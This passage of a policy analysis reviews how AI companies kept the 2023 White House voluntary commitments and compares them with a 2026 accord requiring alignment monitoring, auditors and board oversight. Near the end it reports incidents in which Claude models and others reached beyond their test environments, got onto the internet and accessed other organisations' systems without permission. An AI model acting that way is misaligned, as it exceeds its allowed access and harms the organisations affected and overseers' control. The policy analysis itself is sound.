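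These differences make it hard to accept that the findings "largely agree", at least on individual pledges. The reversed order does not show that the review's verdicts are wrong, because the percentages depend heavily on how many easy questions each pledge received. The two assessments agree more generally that the pledges are vague, that companies differ widely, and that the public has little way to check what the companies do.

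Even that agreement comes from overlapping groups of people. Bommasani took part in both assessments, and the study's authors thank Heikkilä for discussions. This doesn't discredit either assessment, and readers can inspect the study's evidence because a justification was published for every score. But the study would be more useful as independent confirmation if a separate team had produced it.

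### What the pledges changed

Neither assessment can show whether the pledges caused any of the conduct for which it gives companies credit. Bommasani had raised the same doubt in the review. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their actions six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

The July signatories scored 24 percentage points higher than the September signatories. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices fitted the pledges better. Signing earlier seems a less likely explanation, because both groups had more than 15 months before the study's cut-off date. If the researchers are right, part of the July group's high score reflects which companies the White House approached first.

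A better test would apply the same questions to companies' conduct before July 2023 and again later, and would include some companies that are not among the 16 White House signatories. Mistral and xAI are possible candidates. Both joined a separate set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because many White House signatories also joined the Seoul commitments, and Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act came in the same period.

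It is even harder to establish whether the companies' conduct reduced harm. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point through its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rules gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Bommasani's own study therefore did not answer the question he raised in the review about how much work with Thorn actually reduced the risk.

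Testing raises a similar problem. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, based on its o1 model. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." The two accounts concern different models and don't contradict each other. But the study excluded press reports, so a rushed test could have earned the same point as a careful one if the company's documents described both the same way.

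A count of the flaws that outsiders find comes somewhat closer to measuring results. When OpenAI launched its safety bounty, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's separate security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. The discoveries were presumably useful, but the total doesn't show how much harm the flaws would have caused.

Scorecards repeated every year or so can at least track change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani also helped create, scores developers on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It measures openness in general, so a company could score well while breaking a particular White House pledge. Its evidence also depends on companies' cooperation. According to a post by Controlplane Labs, only 30% of companies submitted their own reports for the 2025 edition,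 down from 74%, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves. For the AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of outside experts gives each company its own letter grade. These grades involve as much judgement as Heikkilä's verdicts, but a strong performer cannot raise a weak one's grade.

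## What became of the pledges, from July 2024 to December 2026

Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the pledges on 26 July 2024, four days after MIT Technology Review published its review. The Biden administration announced the signing alongside a progress report on its AI executive order and called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" (The Washington Times, 2024).

That November, Anthropic put up a web page to track its voluntary commitments. *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) reported that the page listed 72 promises from the previous 16 months, a period that begins with the White House event. Anthropic's policy chief hoped the page could be the start of standards for the whole industry. Such a page is more useful to outsiders than a company's reply to a reporter, because anyone can check later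 whether it has changed.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The order had gone further than the pledges by requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government their red-teaming results and how they protected their model weights, and that requirement ended with it. The pledges came three months before the order and did not depend on it, so they stayed in place. But the officials who had negotiated them had left office, and the text does not make anyone else responsible for checking whether companies keep them.

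### The pledges disappear from Anthropic's website

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed that the 2023 pledges were gone from Anthropic's page. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing material included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Promises about AI-generated sexual abuse images, which belong to a separate set of commitments, remained. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the group online that this "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

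Anthropic seems to have fixed the page. The August 2025 version, Anthropic (2025), ends with a list of eight sets of voluntary commitments, with the White House pledges fourth. An archived copy labelled 19 November 2024, Anthropic (2024), has the same list. But that copy also mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project the company launched in February 2025, so its text is later than its label. It may be the repaired page, so it is poor evidence of what the page contained before the Midas Project checked it.

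Heikkilä had warned that companies could opt out of the pledges, and this episode is a partial test of whether they could do so quietly. Anthropic said it wasn't trying to leave, so the episode mainly shows that someone was watching. The Midas Project could catch the change only because Anthropic had published a tracking page. If a company without one dropped a pledge, a watchdog would have nothing to compare, and the pledges don't require a company to announce that it is leaving. Anthropic got some bad publicity despite having disclosed more than it had to, which is a slightly perverse result.

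The page had changed again by 23 July 2026. In that version, Anthropic (2026) labels most sections with the commitments they relate to, such as the G7's international code of conduct and the safety commitments from the Seoul summit, but the 2023 pledges don't appear in any label. Their absence alone doesn't indicate a withdrawal, because they were also missing from the August 2025 labels, when the closing list still included them.

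Much of the pledged work continues under these other labels. Anthropic says it does internal and external red-teaming, runs bug bounties, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and publishes a system card (its term for a model card) for each new model family. Every three to six months, it also publishes reports on its models' risks, which independent outsiders can review. This is more public reporting than the sixth pledge asks for.

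One change went in the opposite direction. The archived copy's heading "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" had become "Cybersecurity Safeguards" by July 2026, and the text below it did not mention insider threats. Of the first seven signatories, Wang and colleagues had credited only Anthropic with a programme against such threats. A heading is weak evidence about a company's actual security, though outsiders have little other evidence, and Anthropic covers the protection of model weights in a separate document.

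### Whether the pledges have expired

The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Two laws now overlap with the pledges on testing (1), model weights (3) and public reporting (6).

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must run adversarial tests, keep the models secure and document them. Most of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers, but developers must also publish a summary of their training data, one of the disclosures Hickok had asked for. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. In the framework, they must explain how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff.

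Anthropic's page separates the company's voluntary promises from its legal duties. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and it kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document that may go further than the law.

No US federal law requires companies to carry out the main duties in any of the eight pledges. European and Californian rules do apply to red-teaming before release, securing model weights and publishing model reports. Some federal laws cover details of the pledges, such as the law requiring online services to report child abuse images they find.

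The expiry condition has probably not been met. The clause treats the pledges as one set, and neither law requires companies to offer bug bounties or to use AI against society's greatest challenges. The White House also called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, so the drafters most likely had American federal rules in mind. Apple signed almost nine months after Biden issued his order, which included reporting duties on tests and weights, so the White House evidently did not think the order had replaced the pledges.

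A company that wanted to leave could still argue that the law has superseded at least three of its promises. Nobody has the authority to rule on that argument, so in practice each company decides whether the pledges still apply.

### The White House accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was also collecting voluntary promises from AI companies. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to let the government review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the terms were not public. This is a step back from 2023, when the White House published the text of the commitments. Without public terms, a review like Heikkilä's would be very hard to do.

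The next agreement was public. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All except xAI had signed the 2023 pledges.

Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft, three of the seven companies in the July 2024 review, did not sign the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

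Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies promised to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
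2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The accord has no penalties and originally had no dates.

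The dates came on 3 December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published them that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team |
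| 31 December 2026 | Engage the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene the board committee for a compliance review |

### How the accord compares with the 2023 pledges

The biggest improvement is in outside checking. The accord requires each company to have an external auditor, which addresses the review's complaint about missing audits, and requires the board to act on the auditor's findings.

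The structure resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a committee of independent directors. But financial auditors work to common accounting standards, publish their opinions and face legal penalties for misconduct. An AI auditor under the accord will, at least at first, assess controls that each company designed for itself. Oddly, the companies must also hire the auditor a month before they need to have the minimum standards in place. Nonnecke's worry in 2024 that the first AI audits could set a poor precedent therefore seems more pressing now.

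The deadlines also make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges, which had none. From January 2027, a reporter can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that can't name one will have missed its deadline. Later progress will be harder to check, because the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work and the companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

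The accord is weaker on public reporting than the 2023 pledges. The sixth of those pledges, though vague, committed companies to publish something about every significant new model. Reports from the accord's four layers go to the board, and of the five December commitments only the roadmap involves an announcement. A company could keep a damning audit private. Because most of the information stays inside the company, the accord does nothing about the thin disclosure the review criticised.

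The accord covers a narrower range of subjects in most ways, but it fills an important gap by including models in training. The 2023 testing pledge concerned major public releases. The wider coverage matters because of recent incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic has reported four in which Claude models got onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed others. Mascellino connects the accord's language on unintended hacking to these disclosures.

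However, the four layers omit bias and discrimination, watermarking and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, all of which the 2023 text covered. They also leave out subjects that the review found missing in 2024, such as copyright and the environment. Trump did say the executives had agreed to help communities near data centres by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs, which may make data centres more popular but isn't a promise to use less energy.

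### The arguments over the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with and drafted the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner the week before. In Stan's retelling, Zuckerberg talked with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at the dinner and then sent a draft to other executives, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Nonnecke's remark about companies writing their own exam applies even more to the accord than to the pledges.

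Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. The signatories also wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and arguing that the executives would police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong. Trump also said that day that the government would not limit a technology in which the United States was leading China.

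The argument from self-interest has some merit, since a visible disaster could ruin a company, but it is less convincing for failures that stay inside the company. Rival companies cannot inspect each other's controls, and the incentive Trump described already existed when the models got out of their test environments.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports a similar division among outside experts. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein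 Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before. This will make it hard to tell what the accord changes, as with the 2023 pledges. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, said on the day of the accord that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them "is still under discussion".
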